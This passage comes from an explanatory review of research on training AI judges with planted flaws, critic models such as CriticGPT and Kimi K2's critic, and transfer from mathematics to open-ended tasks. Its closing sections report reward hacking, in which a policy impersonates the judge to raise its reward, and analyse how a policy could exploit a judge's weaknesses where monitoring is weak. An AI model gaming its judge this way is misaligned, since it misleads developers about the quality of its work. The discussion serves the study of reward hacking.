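Developers who lack labels for open-ended questions can create some. They take an answer to such a question, produce a second version that is worse in a known way, and reward the judge for preferring the first. They can do this without deciding what the best possible answer would be. The judge can then train on essays and advice as well as equations, so its training questions are more like the ones it will judge in use.

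Suppose a user asks for a short essay on why the Roman Republic fell. Developers can turn this request into a training case in five steps:

1. A language model writes an essay in the usual way, about Julius Caesar and the civil wars of the first century BC.
2. The model changes the request slightly, so that it asks why the Western Roman Empire fell.
3. It writes the best essay it can for the changed request, about invasions and lost tax revenue in the fifth century AD.
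4. The judge sees the original request and both essays, writes an analysis and names the better essay.
5. The judge earns a reward of 1 if it names the first essay and 0 if it names the second.

The second essay may be as fluent and well informed as the first, so style helps the judge little. The second essay's only flaw is that it answers a different question. But the label doesn't show which account of the Republic's fall is more convincing, the question two historians would argue about.

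The label can also be wrong. If a user asks how to sleep better and the changed request asks how to fall asleep faster, the answer to the changed request might be more useful.

### From Self-Taught Evaluators to J1

In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2024) used this method to improve Llama-3-70B-Instruct as a judge. They took 20,582 reasoning requests from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and made a pair of answers for each. A model then wrote 15 analyses of every pair. The researchers kept one that reached the intended verdict, or dropped the pair if none did. They fine-tuned the judge on these analyses, then repeated the process with the improved judge. Dropping pairs removes some wrong labels, but it also removes flaws that are too subtle for the current judge to detect.

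After five rounds, the judge's accuracy on RewardBench had risen from 75.4 to 88.3 per cent without any human preference labels. The same procedure with human-labelled pairs reached 87.0 per cent. Accuracy improved most on difficult chat, from 58.9 to 84.2 per cent. The test's resemblance to the training data may explain part of that gain, because RewardBench takes many of its difficult chat pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark that includes responses written for a similar but different instruction.

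How developers plant the flaw affects how well the judge performs. When Wang and colleagues asked a model to write bad answers, the judge scored 80.7 per cent on RewardBench after one round of training, compared with 83.8 per cent when the bad answers came from altered requests. Deliberately bad answers may be too easy to recognise.

Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 on 22,000 pairs of answers. In 17,000 of them, the questions were WildChat requests and one answer had planted flaws. The other 5,000 paired a correct solution to a mathematics problem with one that reached the wrong final answer. Training treated both kinds the same way, as a question, two answers and a known verdict.

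One WildChat request asks whether three objects can be lined up to fit three clues. They can't, because the clues contradict each other. The altered request changes the clues to make an arrangement possible, so its answer, "possible", is wrong for the original. The original request has a definite answer, even though the paper treats WildChat as its source of unverifiable questions. Some of what J1 learned from these "unverifiable" questions may have been how to check correctness.

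J1 trains its judge with reinforcement learning instead of having it imitate selected analyses. The judge makes five attempts at each case, and training compares their rewards. If all five miss the flaw, they earn the same reward, and the judge learns nothing from the case about which verdict is right. Planted flaws are therefore most useful when the judge finds them some of the time. Whitehouse and colleagues also tried penalising wrong verdicts and rewarding a tidy format, but neither helped consistently.

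#### The order of the answers

On JudgeBench, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model was right 67.4 per cent of the time with the answers in one order and 42.3 per cent with the order reversed. Whitehouse and colleagues put both orders of every pair into the same training batch, which raised the share of pairs the judge got right in both orders from 32.3 to 42.0 per cent. Rewarding the judge only when both verdicts were right raised that share to 45.4 per cent. Most of this was a gain in consistency, as the judge's average accuracy over the two orders rose only from 54.9 to 58.5 per cent.

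Another version of J1 scores each answer separately from 0 to 10, so the order can't affect the result. The developers don't know what score an essay on the Roman Republic deserves, but they know which of the two essays should score higher, and they reward the judge for scoring that one higher. On verifiable questions, this version of the small judge ranked 53.8 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 43.9 per cent for the version that had to be right in both orders. The scoring version gave both answers the same score in 9.4 per cent of pairs. The best J1 judge was trained both to compare pairs and to score single answers.

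#### Scores on correctness and preference

The table compares the judges before and after training. The middle column tests whether a judge can tell which response meets several requirements at once, such as a one-sentence summary of fewer than 15 words that includes a given word. Public votes are people's choices between two chatbot responses. (Most of the figures for public votes are calculated from published averages, so they could be off by a few tenths of a point.)

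| Judge | Correctness (%) | Detailed instructions (%) | Public votes (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama, 8B | 54.7 → 59.2 | 30.2 → 48.3 | 56.5 → 60.3 |
| Llama, 70B | 65.7 → 72.9 | 52.2 → 69.3 | 65.9 → 66.3 |
| Qwen3, 32B | 66.5 → 76.8 | 70.0 → 77.1 | 66.5 → 66.8 |

All three judges got much better at recognising correct answers and checking instructions, the skills their training pairs rewarded. The two larger judges barely improved at matching public votes. They may have had little room to improve, since DeepSeek's BTRM, which was trained on preference labels, reached only 68.3 per cent on the same votes.

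Wang and colleagues found a similar split. Their judge gained 13 points on RewardBench, but its agreement with people on MT-Bench, a set of conversations, rose only from 77.8 to 78.9 per cent. It improved more on HelpSteer2, from 65.5 to 71.0. People had rated each HelpSteer2 response for helpfulness, correctness and several other qualities, so the standard was closer to what the planted flaws test.

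In one of J1's published analyses, a user asks only about protective equipment rules for qualified workers. J1 chooses the response that sticks to this request over one that adds a point about training other people. That is a sensible basis for the choice, but it is also what J1 learns to check from the altered requests. If both responses had stuck to the request, J1 would have had to choose between them on some other basis.

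#### CompassJudger-2

In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained judges on a wider range of tasks, using public preference collections, exam and mathematics questions with known answers, and pairs of chat responses that differed in style. The instructions for the style pairs specified which style to prefer, so the judge had to apply that standard instead of its own preferences.

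A larger model wrote several analyses of each case, and the researchers kept those that reached the labelled verdict. They then fine-tuned the judge on these analyses with an extra loss that applies only to the verdict itself:

loss = max(0, γ − log P(right verdict) + log P(wrong verdict)).

This loss falls to zero once the right verdict is sufficiently more likely than the wrong one. With a margin γ of 1, for example, the right verdict must be about 2.7 times as likely. The judge therefore gets a direct reward for its verdict, in addition to learning to imitate the analysis.

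The 32-billion-parameter judge improved from 59.8 to 65.5 per cent on JudgeBench, which tests correctness, and from 85.6 to 92.6 on RewardBench. But its score fell from 75.0 to 73.0 on RMB and from 63.0 to 62.2 on the researchers' own benchmark of real user requests. The correct verdict on this last benchmark is the majority choice of three large AI models, so the score measures agreement with those models.

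The 7-billion-parameter judge improved on all four benchmarks, with the largest gain on JudgeBench, where its score rose from 23.2 to 63.1 per cent. The low starting score probably reflects inconsistent or unusable verdicts as well as poor judgment. Training could make the verdicts consistent and usable without teaching the judge to find more flaws.

### Comparing mathematics with planted flaws

J1 trained on mathematics and planted flaws together. Wang and colleagues compared data sources by training a separate copy of the same Llama model on each. The mathematics pairs came from GSM8K, a set of school word problems with known answers, and the safety pairs had human preference labels. The table gives accuracy on the four sections of RewardBench.

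| Training pairs | Chat (%) | Difficult chat (%) | Safety (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Mathematics, known answers | 96.1 | 58.8 | 79.4 | 83.0 |
| Coding requests, planted flaws | 96.6 | 55.9 | 85.3 | 79.7 |
| Reasoning requests, planted flaws | 97.5 | 70.6 | 84.2 | 81.6 |
| Safety, preference labels | 97.2 | 55.4 | 87.0 | 78.8 |

Training on mathematics didn't improve the judge's accuracy on difficult chat, while training on planted flaws in answers to reasoning requests raised it by 11.7 points. This supports the idea that training on open-ended requests adds something that mathematics doesn't. But training on planted flaws in answers to coding requests lowered accuracy on difficult chat by 3 points. The researchers made both sets in the same way, so learning to notice an answer to the wrong coding question evidently didn't teach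 the judge to notice the same flaw in conversation.

Training on mathematics pairs raised the safety score from 69.2 to 79.4, while training on safety labels raised it to 87.0. Mathematics therefore gave 57 per cent of the gain from safety labels, and coding requests with planted flaws gave 90 per cent. School word problems contain almost nothing about safety, and all four kinds of training pair helped, so much of the gain probably came from practice at comparing two responses and giving a verdict. If so, a few hundred pairs on almost any subject might work as well.

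Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained one judge on 2,500 competition mathematics problems and another on 2,500 WildChat requests with planted flaws. This comparison is closer to J1, which later used the same kind of training data.

| Training pairs | Chat (%) | Difficult chat (%) | Safety (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
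| Mathematics | 98.6 | 79.8 | 90.1 | 93.4 |
| WildChat, planted flaws | 98.3 | 82.9 | 91.7 | 89.3 |

Both judges averaged about 90.5 per cent. The WildChat judge did better on difficult chat and safety, and the mathematics judge did better on reasoning, but only by 2 to 4 points. On difficult chat, the mathematics judge's gain from training would be 86 per cent of the WildChat judge's gain if the untrained model scored 60, and 61 per cent if it scored 75.

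This is the most direct evidence here that judging skill transfers from mathematics to chat, but it conflicts with Wang and colleagues' result for difficult chat. Competition problems may teach more careful checking than school word problems. The training methods also differed, with Saha and colleagues using DPO and Wang and colleagues using imitation. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, two of the three mathematics judges learned much less from imitation.

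Saha and colleagues' full judge, trained on about 22,000 mathematics and chat pairs, scored 93.8 per cent on RewardBench. It had nearly nine times as much data as either of the two smaller judges, so its score doesn't show that mixing the sources helped. Testing that would require three judges trained on equal amounts of data: one on mathematics, one on chat and one on an even mix of the two.

### CriticGPT and the answers rated flawless

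In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code. To keep the bugs difficult, the contractors also checked that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three tries, although the researchers did not enforce this rule strictly.

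CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, learned to write critiques of code with inserted bugs. Contractors ranked critiques of the same program, a reward model learned to predict their rankings, and CriticGPT was trained on the reward model's scores. The inserted bug gave the contractors something definite to look for, though it did not determine the reward by itself. Contractors agreed more often about which critique was better when they had a description of the bug.

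McAleese and colleagues then asked CriticGPT to criticise answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers had nothing to do with code, the subject CriticGPT was trained on. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24 per cent of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When other contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings only 6 per cent of the time.

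CriticGPT therefore seems to have been useful well beyond code, but the two percentages are not directly comparable. The 24 per cent comes only from answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and some reviewers may have accepted a critique because it sounded convincing. The test included no untrained critic, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from planted bugs. CriticGPT's reward model was also trained on ordinary ChatGPT preference data, which could have taught it about other subjects directly.

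In the other 76 per cent of cases, the reviewer did not think the reported problem substantially lowered the rating. Some of those problems were probably real but minor, and others were probably invented. The paper charts the rate of invented problems for code but gives no figure for the answers rated flawless. On code, CriticGPT reported both invented and trivial problems less often than ChatGPT did, but much more often than people did. McAleese and colleagues consider its rate still quite high. Contractors working with CriticGPT reported fewer invented problems than CriticGPT alone and caught about as many bugs.

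Critics that make more claims catch more bugs but also report more that don't exist. Rewarding a critic only for mentioning the planted bug would therefore encourage long lists of complaints. J1's task avoids this because a judge that finds fault with both answers still has to pick one. But a judge that always has to choose a worse answer doesn't learn to recognize when an answer has no serious flaw, which CriticGPT had to do when it reviewed good work.

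### Planted flaws and natural flaws

A judge that finds planted flaws may miss flaws that models make by accident. On the essay pairs, for example, a judge could succeed by checking which essay uses more of the request's words. That rule would work nearly every time in training, but would fail when both essays are about the Republic and one gets Caesar's motives wrong.

McAleese and colleagues tested for one such shortcut by training models to tell whether a contractor had tampered with a piece of code. Small models had difficulty with this, so the inserted bugs had no obvious features that gave them away. Larger models did better, though, and a more capable judge might notice clues that its developers can't see.

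They also tested critics on natural bugs, which were ChatGPT mistakes that contractors had caught during ordinary work. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time for natural bugs and more than 80 per cent for planted ones. Part of this gap may be because people find the natural bugs easier, which made the human critiques harder to beat.

Another comparison gives stronger evidence that CriticGPT had adapted to planted bugs. Its advantage over ChatGPT was larger on planted bugs than on natural ones, and it learned not to report many types of error that contractors had rarely inserted. Without an additional search for longer critiques, it could be less thorough than ChatGPT on natural bugs. But the production version of ChatGPT had received more training. Compared with a version that had received a similar amount of training, CriticGPT caught more natural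 bugs and raised fewer false alarms.

Even so, critics that McAleese and colleagues trained only on unedited code, without planted bugs, did much worse on both kinds of bug. The researchers suspect that contractors disagreed too much about critiques when they had no known bug to refer to. So a developer may have to choose between cleaner labels for somewhat artificial flaws and noisier labels for natural ones.

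A person had already found the natural bugs in this comparison. Oversight also needs a judge to find flaws that people miss, and an experiment on competitive programming comes closer to testing that. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working program from a pair without running either, while automated tests supplied the ground truth. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic did not significantly help them. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computation. ChatGPT had made many attempts at each problem to find a working program, while the critic wrote only one critique of each program. The researchers did not study in depth whether more computation would have helped.

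#### Flaws that nobody can describe

To plant a flaw, a developer has to know that a change makes an answer worse, which is much easier than knowing which answer is best. In a plan for merging two hospitals, for example, the developer could change a figure so that the budget no longer adds up, or remove the arrangements for moving patients between sites. A judge could learn to find these flaws even if hospital administrators disagreed about the plan as a whole.

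Other changes have unknown effects. Closing the smaller emergency department in the second year instead of the first might make the plan better or worse, so a developer can't label either version as the better one. A developer also can't deliberately plant an error that every expert currently accepts as true, because the developer would have to know it was false.

Altering the request avoids the need to describe each flaw, but it produces only one type of flaw, an answer to a different question. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert flaws that look more like the mistakes models make naturally. Such a model might plant errors too subtle for people to find, while the developers would know where each one was. The developers would still need a reason to believe that the edit had made the answer worse. They have one when the edit breaks a step in a machine-checked proof, but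 usually not when it subtly changes a hospital's priorities.

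## Models that both answer and judge

Planted flaws give a judge more cases to learn from, but developers have to create them. A model that both answers questions and judges answers might become a better judge without them. It uses the same weights for both tasks, so training it to solve mathematics problems also changes how it judges, even on questions that nobody can label.

In mathematics, the change will probably help, because a model that can solve a problem can compare its own answer with the one it is judging. DeepSeek-GRM judged far more accurately when it had a correct answer for comparison. The hospital plans have no such answer, though practice at solving problems might still teach useful habits, such as redoing a calculation or looking for a case that breaks a rule. But a model that uses the same weights to answer and to judge may also make the same mistakes in both. If it wrongly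 assumes that ambulances can cope with the closure of an emergency department, it may write a plan based on that assumption and then rate the plan highly.

### Kimi K2's critic

The Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI used this approach for K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, described in *Kimi K2* (2025). The model is both the policy, which the team calls the actor, and the judge, which it calls the critic.

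Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned K2 on public and in-house preference data to make it a competent critic. During reinforcement learning, the actor writes several answers to an open-ended request, such as one for a short story, and the critic ranks them by comparing pairs against rubrics. Some rubrics set out the values the team wants its assistant to have, and others target tricks that could earn a high rank without a better answer. Staff also write rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. Unless the team makes a rubric mandatory, the critic has some freedom to weigh it against its own learned preferences.

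The actor also works on questions with automatic checks, and the results keep updating the critic. For example, if the actor writes two programs and only one passes its tests, the critic can learn to rank the passing program higher. K2's critic is therefore a co-trained judge, and its new labels always cover the kind of answer the actor currently writes. The team says this allows "the performance gains from verifiable tasks to enhance the critic's judgment" on tasks with no explicit reward.

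That is a direct claim of transfer, but neither the method description nor the main results include an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes. The relevant one would keep the preference data and the rubrics but stop updating the critic with results from verifiable questions. If the full critic agreed with experts on open-ended answers more often than the ablated critic did, the difference would be due to those updates.

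K2 did well on open-ended tasks. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard 2.0, a benchmark in which an AI model compares answers with reference answers, K2 had a win rate of 85.0 per cent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came second of the seven models compared, with 72.8 per cent. On the benchmark's hard prompts, K2 scored 54.5 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 59.7 per cent. These results fit the team's claim, but the preference data and rubrics alone could also have produced them. That is the more natural explanation, because K2 led in creative writing, where passing tests and matching reference answers seem least relevant.

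### Training a judge on the policy's own answers

Researchers at Meta tested parts of a similar arrangement separately in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*. Their policy, a small Alibaba model called Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 answers to each problem in a set. The solutions were complicated expressions, such as matrices or systems of inequalities, which simple checking programs often fail to compare correctly. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, labelled each answer right or wrong, and the researchers used about 19,000 of the labelled answers to train judges by reinforcement learning.

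Training raised a 32-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on unseen answers by about 10 points. A copy of the policy, trained in the same way to judge its own answers, hardly improved. The researchers then used each judge, without reference answers, as a reward model for the policy. The table shows the policy's average score on five mathematics competitions.

| Judge that supplied the rewards | Policy's score (%) |
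|---|---:|
| None (policy before training) | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained as a judge | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on its own answers | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained as a judge | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on the policy's answers | 43.4 |

The small model could improve by judging its own answers, but training it as a judge brought no further improvement. This is a reason for caution about designs like K2's, in which the critic is no more capable than the actor. However, K2 is much larger, and a model with 1.7 billion parameters may be too weak to learn much from being told which of its answers were wrong.

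Another comparison supports K2's practice of updating the critic on current answers. When the Meta researchers trained two versions of the 32-billion-parameter judge on other models' answers, the policy reached only 41.1 per cent with one and 40.4 per cent with the other, slightly less than with the untrained judge. Singh and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on weak models' answers transferred well to strong models' answers. However, they scored the judges' verdicts directly, whereas the Meta researchers scored a policy after it had trained on them, and a judge can become more accurate on average without becoming more useful for training. The Meta result is also fragile, because nearly all the advantage over the better of the two judges trained on other models' answers came from two of the five competitions.

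#### The chat experiment

The Meta researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,000 chat requests. The model wrote several answers to each request, then judged them in pairs, scoring each answer from 0 to 10. The reward for each answer was the average of its scores.

On AlpacaEval, another benchmark in which an AI model compares answers with reference answers, this raised the policy's length-adjusted score from 37.5 to 43.9 per cent. A leading scalar reward model raised it to 43.0 per cent. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard 2.0, the policy's own judgments raised its score from 6.9 to 14.7 per cent. The same scalar model raised it to only 8.4 per cent, but a different one raised it to 15.8 per cent.

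So even a small model can judge its own chat answers well enough to improve them. But the experiment does not show that learning to judge mathematics helps with chat, because the judge appears to have been the untrained Qwen3-1.7B. The description of the experiment and the table of results both name that model, although one caption attributes the chat results to the judge trained on mathematics. The researchers expect that training the judge would improve chat answers further, but they leave this to future work.

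The results also depended on how many answers the model judged at once. When it scored one answer at a time, its own score on Arena-Hard's hard prompts fell from 6.4 to 5.3 per cent. Scoring answers in pairs raised it to 8.5 per cent, and in threes to 10.1. Comparing answers seems to bring out judging ability that scoring them separately does not, although the margins of error are close to one percentage point.

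### Chat scores after training on mathematics

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how much training on verifiable questions helps a model answer open-ended ones, though not how much it helps the model judge answers. They used the same reinforcement learning method and number of questions (5,000) in every run, and varied only the source of the questions and how they rewarded the answers. The mathematics questions came from MATH, and an automatic check compared each final answer with the reference. For chat, a scalar reward model trained on human preferences scored the whole answer.

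The following results show the share of gain transferred, calculated by applying the formula to the models' answers with chat as the target domain. The Arena-Hard scores here come from an older version of the benchmark than K2's scores do.

| Starting model | Benchmark | Before training (%) | Trained on mathematics (%) | Trained on chat (%) | Share of gain transferred |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
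| Qwen3-4B-Base | AlpacaEval | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Arena-Hard | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AlpacaEval | 14.2 | 35.6 | 63.6 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Arena-Hard | 45.6 | 69.0 | 85.1 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AlpacaEval | 20.8 | 23.3 | 35.1 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 26.0 | 27.2 | 45.9 | 0.06 |

Training on mathematics gave the Qwen models between 40% and 70% of the gain they got from chat training, but it gave the Llama model very little. Two runs of another set-up, identical except for their random seed, differed by 1.5 points on AlpacaEval and 0.4 on Arena-Hard, so Llama's gains of 2.5 and 1.2 points on these benchmarks are not much larger than chance variation.

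These scores, given by Qwen2-72B-Instruct, measure the models' answers rather than their verdicts. When Gemini 3.8 Flash regraded some of the answers, the models ranked in the same order but scored much lower. On AlpacaEval, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 8.9 per cent after training on mathematics and 21.9 per cent after training on chat. Gemini did not grade the untrained model, but whatever its score would have been, training on mathematics produced at most 0.41 of the gain from training on chat.

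Yin and colleagues did not test whether their models had become better judges. Each run took about three hours on eight graphics processors, so a test would take little compute. The mathematics-trained model, the chat-trained model and the model they started from could all judge the same open-ended answers, and their judgments could be compared with existing expert ratings.

#### Learning to answer like an assistant

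The Qwen and Llama results probably differ in large part because the models had different starting points. Qwen started as a base model, which had learned to continue text but had little or no training as an assistant. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had already learned to follow instructions. If much of what Qwen learned from mathematics was how to read a request, answer it and stop, Llama had much less to gain.

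Some of Qwen's improvement clearly came from learning to stop. On Arena-Hard, 25.6 per cent of the 4-billion-parameter base model's responses hit the length limit, compared with 3.2 per cent after training on mathematics. If all the cut-off responses lost, but would have won as often as the others had the model finished them, then finishing them would have raised the base model's score from 26.5 to about 35.6 per cent. That would account for roughly 9 of the 37.7 points it gained, so there must have been other improvements too.

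The timing of the gains also suggests that the model was learning basic habits. After one pass through the mathematics questions, its score on a mathematics test had risen from 71.6 to 75.6 per cent, but its AlpacaEval score was 3.0. By the fifth pass, its AlpacaEval score had reached 27.2, and its score on short programming tasks had gone from 7.3 to 81.1. Ten further passes added only 2.7 points on AlpacaEval, while the model trained on chat improved from 42.4 to 61.2 over the same ten passes. More verifiable questions don't seem to help either. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained from the same base model on 46 times as many of them, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval.

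Yin and colleagues also trained a model on chat and then on mathematics. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, while its Arena-Hard score barely changed, from 79.4 to 80.2. After the chat training, the model had little left to learn about answering requests, and the mathematics training did not make it better at chat.

Two facts suggest that this does not explain the whole difference. First, Llama gained 3.2 points on the mathematics test, compared with 8.2 for the smaller Qwen model, so it had less new skill to carry over. Second, practice with conversations is not enough to produce Qwen's gains. Fine-tuning the same Qwen model to imitate 5,000 conversations lowered its AlpacaEval score to 2.6 and its Arena-Hard score to 12.6. Those conversations, from a 2023 collection, may have been poor examples, but reinforcement learning on mathematics evidently taught the model something that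 imitating them did not.

#### When the starting score is unreliable

A base model's score also depends on how researchers run the test. Yin and colleagues and the Meta researchers both tested Qwen3-4B-Base on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Yin and colleagues found that it answered 43.4 per cent correctly both before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The Meta researchers found that it answered only 18.1 per cent correctly, which is worse than guessing, and 43.6 per cent after training on their collection of mathematics and physics problems.

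The trained model did much better than the untrained one on multiple-choice science questions in the Meta test, but no better in the other experiment. In the Meta test, the base model probably often failed to give a usable answer, and training fixed that. As with the smaller CompassJudger-2 judge, a low score before training can make almost any training appear to transfer.

The target-trained score can be misleading too. When the Meta researchers trained the model on multiple-choice questions instead, it reached only 29.3 per cent on GPQA-Diamond. Training on problems without options brought more than twice the gain of training on the target format. The researchers suspect that the model could work backwards from the options instead of deriving an answer. A share above one can therefore mean that training on the target was poor.

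### Whether the questions or the reward limit transfer

Training on mathematics differs from training on chat in both the questions and the reward, so either could explain why the mathematics-trained model stayed so far behind. Yin and colleagues separated the two effects, and also used WebInstruct, a collection of questions with known answers from science, business, history and other subjects. The table gives AlpacaEval scores for Qwen3-4B-Base.

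| Training questions | Rewarded for a correct final answer (%) | Rewarded by the reward model (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mathematics | 29.9 | 34.3 |
| Several subjects, known answers | 35.1 | 47.8 |
| Chat | – | 61.2 |

Switching to the reward model added 12.7 points on the broader questions but only 4.4 on mathematics questions, probably because two correct answers to a history question can differ in more ways than two correct answers to an equation. The reward model could give the clearer or more useful answer a higher score, while the check scored both the same. Some of the chat-trained model's lead may come from preferences that the reward model and the grader share. But length and formatting don't explain the whole lead, since it remained after Arena-Hard's statistical correction for both.

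This weakens the case that solving verifiable problems will teach a model what makes an open-ended answer good. A reward for a correct final answer doesn't favor one correct answer over another, and many verifiable questions leave little room for such preferences. But a judge comparing two sound hospital plans would need to decide which is better.

Transfer from chat to mathematics was much stronger. The model trained on chat scored 79.2 per cent on the mathematics test, close to the 79.8 per cent scored by the model trained on mathematics, although only 4.4 per cent of the chat requests were about mathematics or statistics. On the harder AIME competitions, it gained about 60 per cent as much as the model trained on mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model trained on preferences may have learned something about correctness.

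The base model may also have had most of the mathematical ability already, so that almost any reinforcement learning could bring it out. Training on only a thousand chat requests raised its score on the mathematics test from 71.6 to 76.4. Yin and colleagues argue that the model's reasoning improved, because reasoning errors fell from 26.6 to 20.0 per cent of answers while format errors were rare throughout. However, they counted endless repetition and mere restatement of the problem as reasoning errors. Some of the measured improvement in reasoning could therefore have come from the model getting better at finishing its answers, which also helped it on chat.

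Developers can combine the two kinds of training. The set-up closest to K2's trained a model on half mathematics questions, scored by an automatic check, and half chat requests, scored by the reward model. That model scored 81.0 per cent on the mathematics test and 46.5 on AlpacaEval. When the reward model scored both halves, the results were 78.6 and 54.0. Unlike K2's critic, this reward model did not change during training, so the results don't show whether the checked answers would have made it a better judge of chat.

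### The dispute over open-ended ability

All these controlled experiments use small models. Researchers disagree about whether the most capable models are improving as quickly on open-ended tasks as on verifiable ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between the two. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that every capability it can measure has followed the same curve, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord disputed that claim in June 2026.

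Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its employees' most open-ended coding tasks reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 points in six months. Open-ended here means that a task lacks a clear specification, but its result may still be easy to check. In Anthropic's example, Claude had to find out why tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing. It found the setting responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. A Claude model also judged which sessions succeeded. If it tends to make the same mistakes as the model doing the work, it will count some failures as successes.

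Another of Anthropic's tests comes closer to measuring judgment. The company collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. Several models were given the session up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, which also had access to how the session turned out, judged whether the proposal or the researcher's choice was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and the best model of April 2026 won 64 per cent.

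The judge knew how the session ended, which gave it some of the ground truth that a person lacks when choosing what to try next. This makes the test a good model for other questions whose answers become known only later. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the win rates don't show that Claude has better judgment than researchers. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative, because every model faced the same kind of moment. Anthropic says that large gaps remain in choosing goals, and in METR's tests models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

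The two positions are partly compatible. If success rose from 40 to 90 per cent on verifiable tasks and from 20 to 50 per cent on open-ended ones, both abilities would have improved quickly while the gap between them doubled. Even if open-ended ability improved just as fast, verifiable training might not be the cause. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, training with a reward model based on human preferences improved chat much more than training on mathematics did.

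## What happens when answers are optimised against the judge

A benchmark measures a judge's accuracy on answers collected in advance. In training, the policy keeps writing new answers, and the kinds that get high scores become more common. A judge that is usually right can then do badly, because training steers the policy towards the bad answers that the judge accepts.

Suppose a judge trained on mathematics wrongly accepts 0.5 per cent of bad answers in mathematics and 5 per cent in policy advice. It still rejects 95 per cent of bad answers in policy advice, so its skill seems to have transferred well. But if a policy tries 50 independent bad answers to each question, the probability that the judge accepts at least one is 1 − 0.995^50, or 22 per cent, in mathematics and 1 − 0.95^50, or 92 per cent, in policy advice. Five attempts in policy advice give the policy about the same chance of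 success as 50 in mathematics.

The share of gain transferred can hide this problem. Suppose the judge wrongly accepted 20 per cent of bad policy answers before training. Training on mathematics cut that to 5 per cent, and training on policy advice itself would have cut it to 0.5 per cent. Mathematics training then achieved 15 of the possible 19.5 points, a share of 0.77. But over 50 attempts, the untrained judge almost always accepts at least one bad answer, the judge trained on mathematics does so 92 per cent of the time, and the judge trained on policy advice does so 22 per cent of the time. Measured this way, the share is 0.10.

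Real attempts are not independent. If the judge's errors are all on a few questions, extra attempts at other questions won't find any, and 92 per cent is too pessimistic. The figure is too optimistic if the errors concern one type of answer, such as advice in the style of an official report, because training can teach the policy to write that type every time.

Kenton and colleagues ran a version of their mathematics experiment without a critic. The policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a pattern researchers call reward hacking. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its answers contained text that impersonated the judge or the missing critic. The judge's written analyses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

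Kenton and colleagues also repeated the training with a fifth of the problems. The policy that learned from an automatic check did much worse on new problems than on its training problems. The policy that learned from the judge had a smaller gap between the rewards it earned on the two sets. They conclude that convincing a judge generalises more easily than doing mathematics correctly, perhaps because a judge has the same weaknesses on every question. All their problems were mathematical, but if the pattern holds across subjects, the tricks that fool a judge may transfer better than the judging skill that should stop them.

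### Updating the judge with labels from mathematics

A judge trained alongside the model it scores, like the critic in Kimi K2, keeps learning from automatic checks. If it accepts a wrong solution in mathematics, its next update can correct the error. Policy advice has no such check, so errors in judging it go uncorrected.

Suppose co-training cuts the judge's rate of wrongly accepting bad answers in mathematics from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent. Over 50 attempts, the policy's chance of finding a bad answer that the judge accepts falls from 22 to 5 per cent. In policy advice, that chance is still 92 per cent. A policy can easily tell a request for advice from an equation, so it can learn to solve equations properly and exploit the judge when giving advice. Developers who monitor the judge only in mathematics would see it improve and miss the exploitation.

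One reply is that the correction may also transfer. Impersonating the judge is the same trick in any subject, so a judge that learns to ignore it in mathematics might also ignore it in a hospital plan. The explanation that Kenton and colleagues suggest supports this, because if a judge has the same weaknesses on every question, fixing them on some should help on others.

The reply is less convincing for tricks with no counterpart in mathematics, such as failing to mention the patients a plan would harm. The correction also can't remove a shortcut that works in every verifiable subject, because no label ever counts against it. Partial transfer helps surprisingly little. If the correction halved the judge's error rate in policy advice, from 5 to 2.5 per cent, the policy being optimised against the judge would still succeed 72 per cent of the time. Reducing that success rate to 22 per cent would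 require a tenfold cut in the judge's error rate, to 0.5 per cent.

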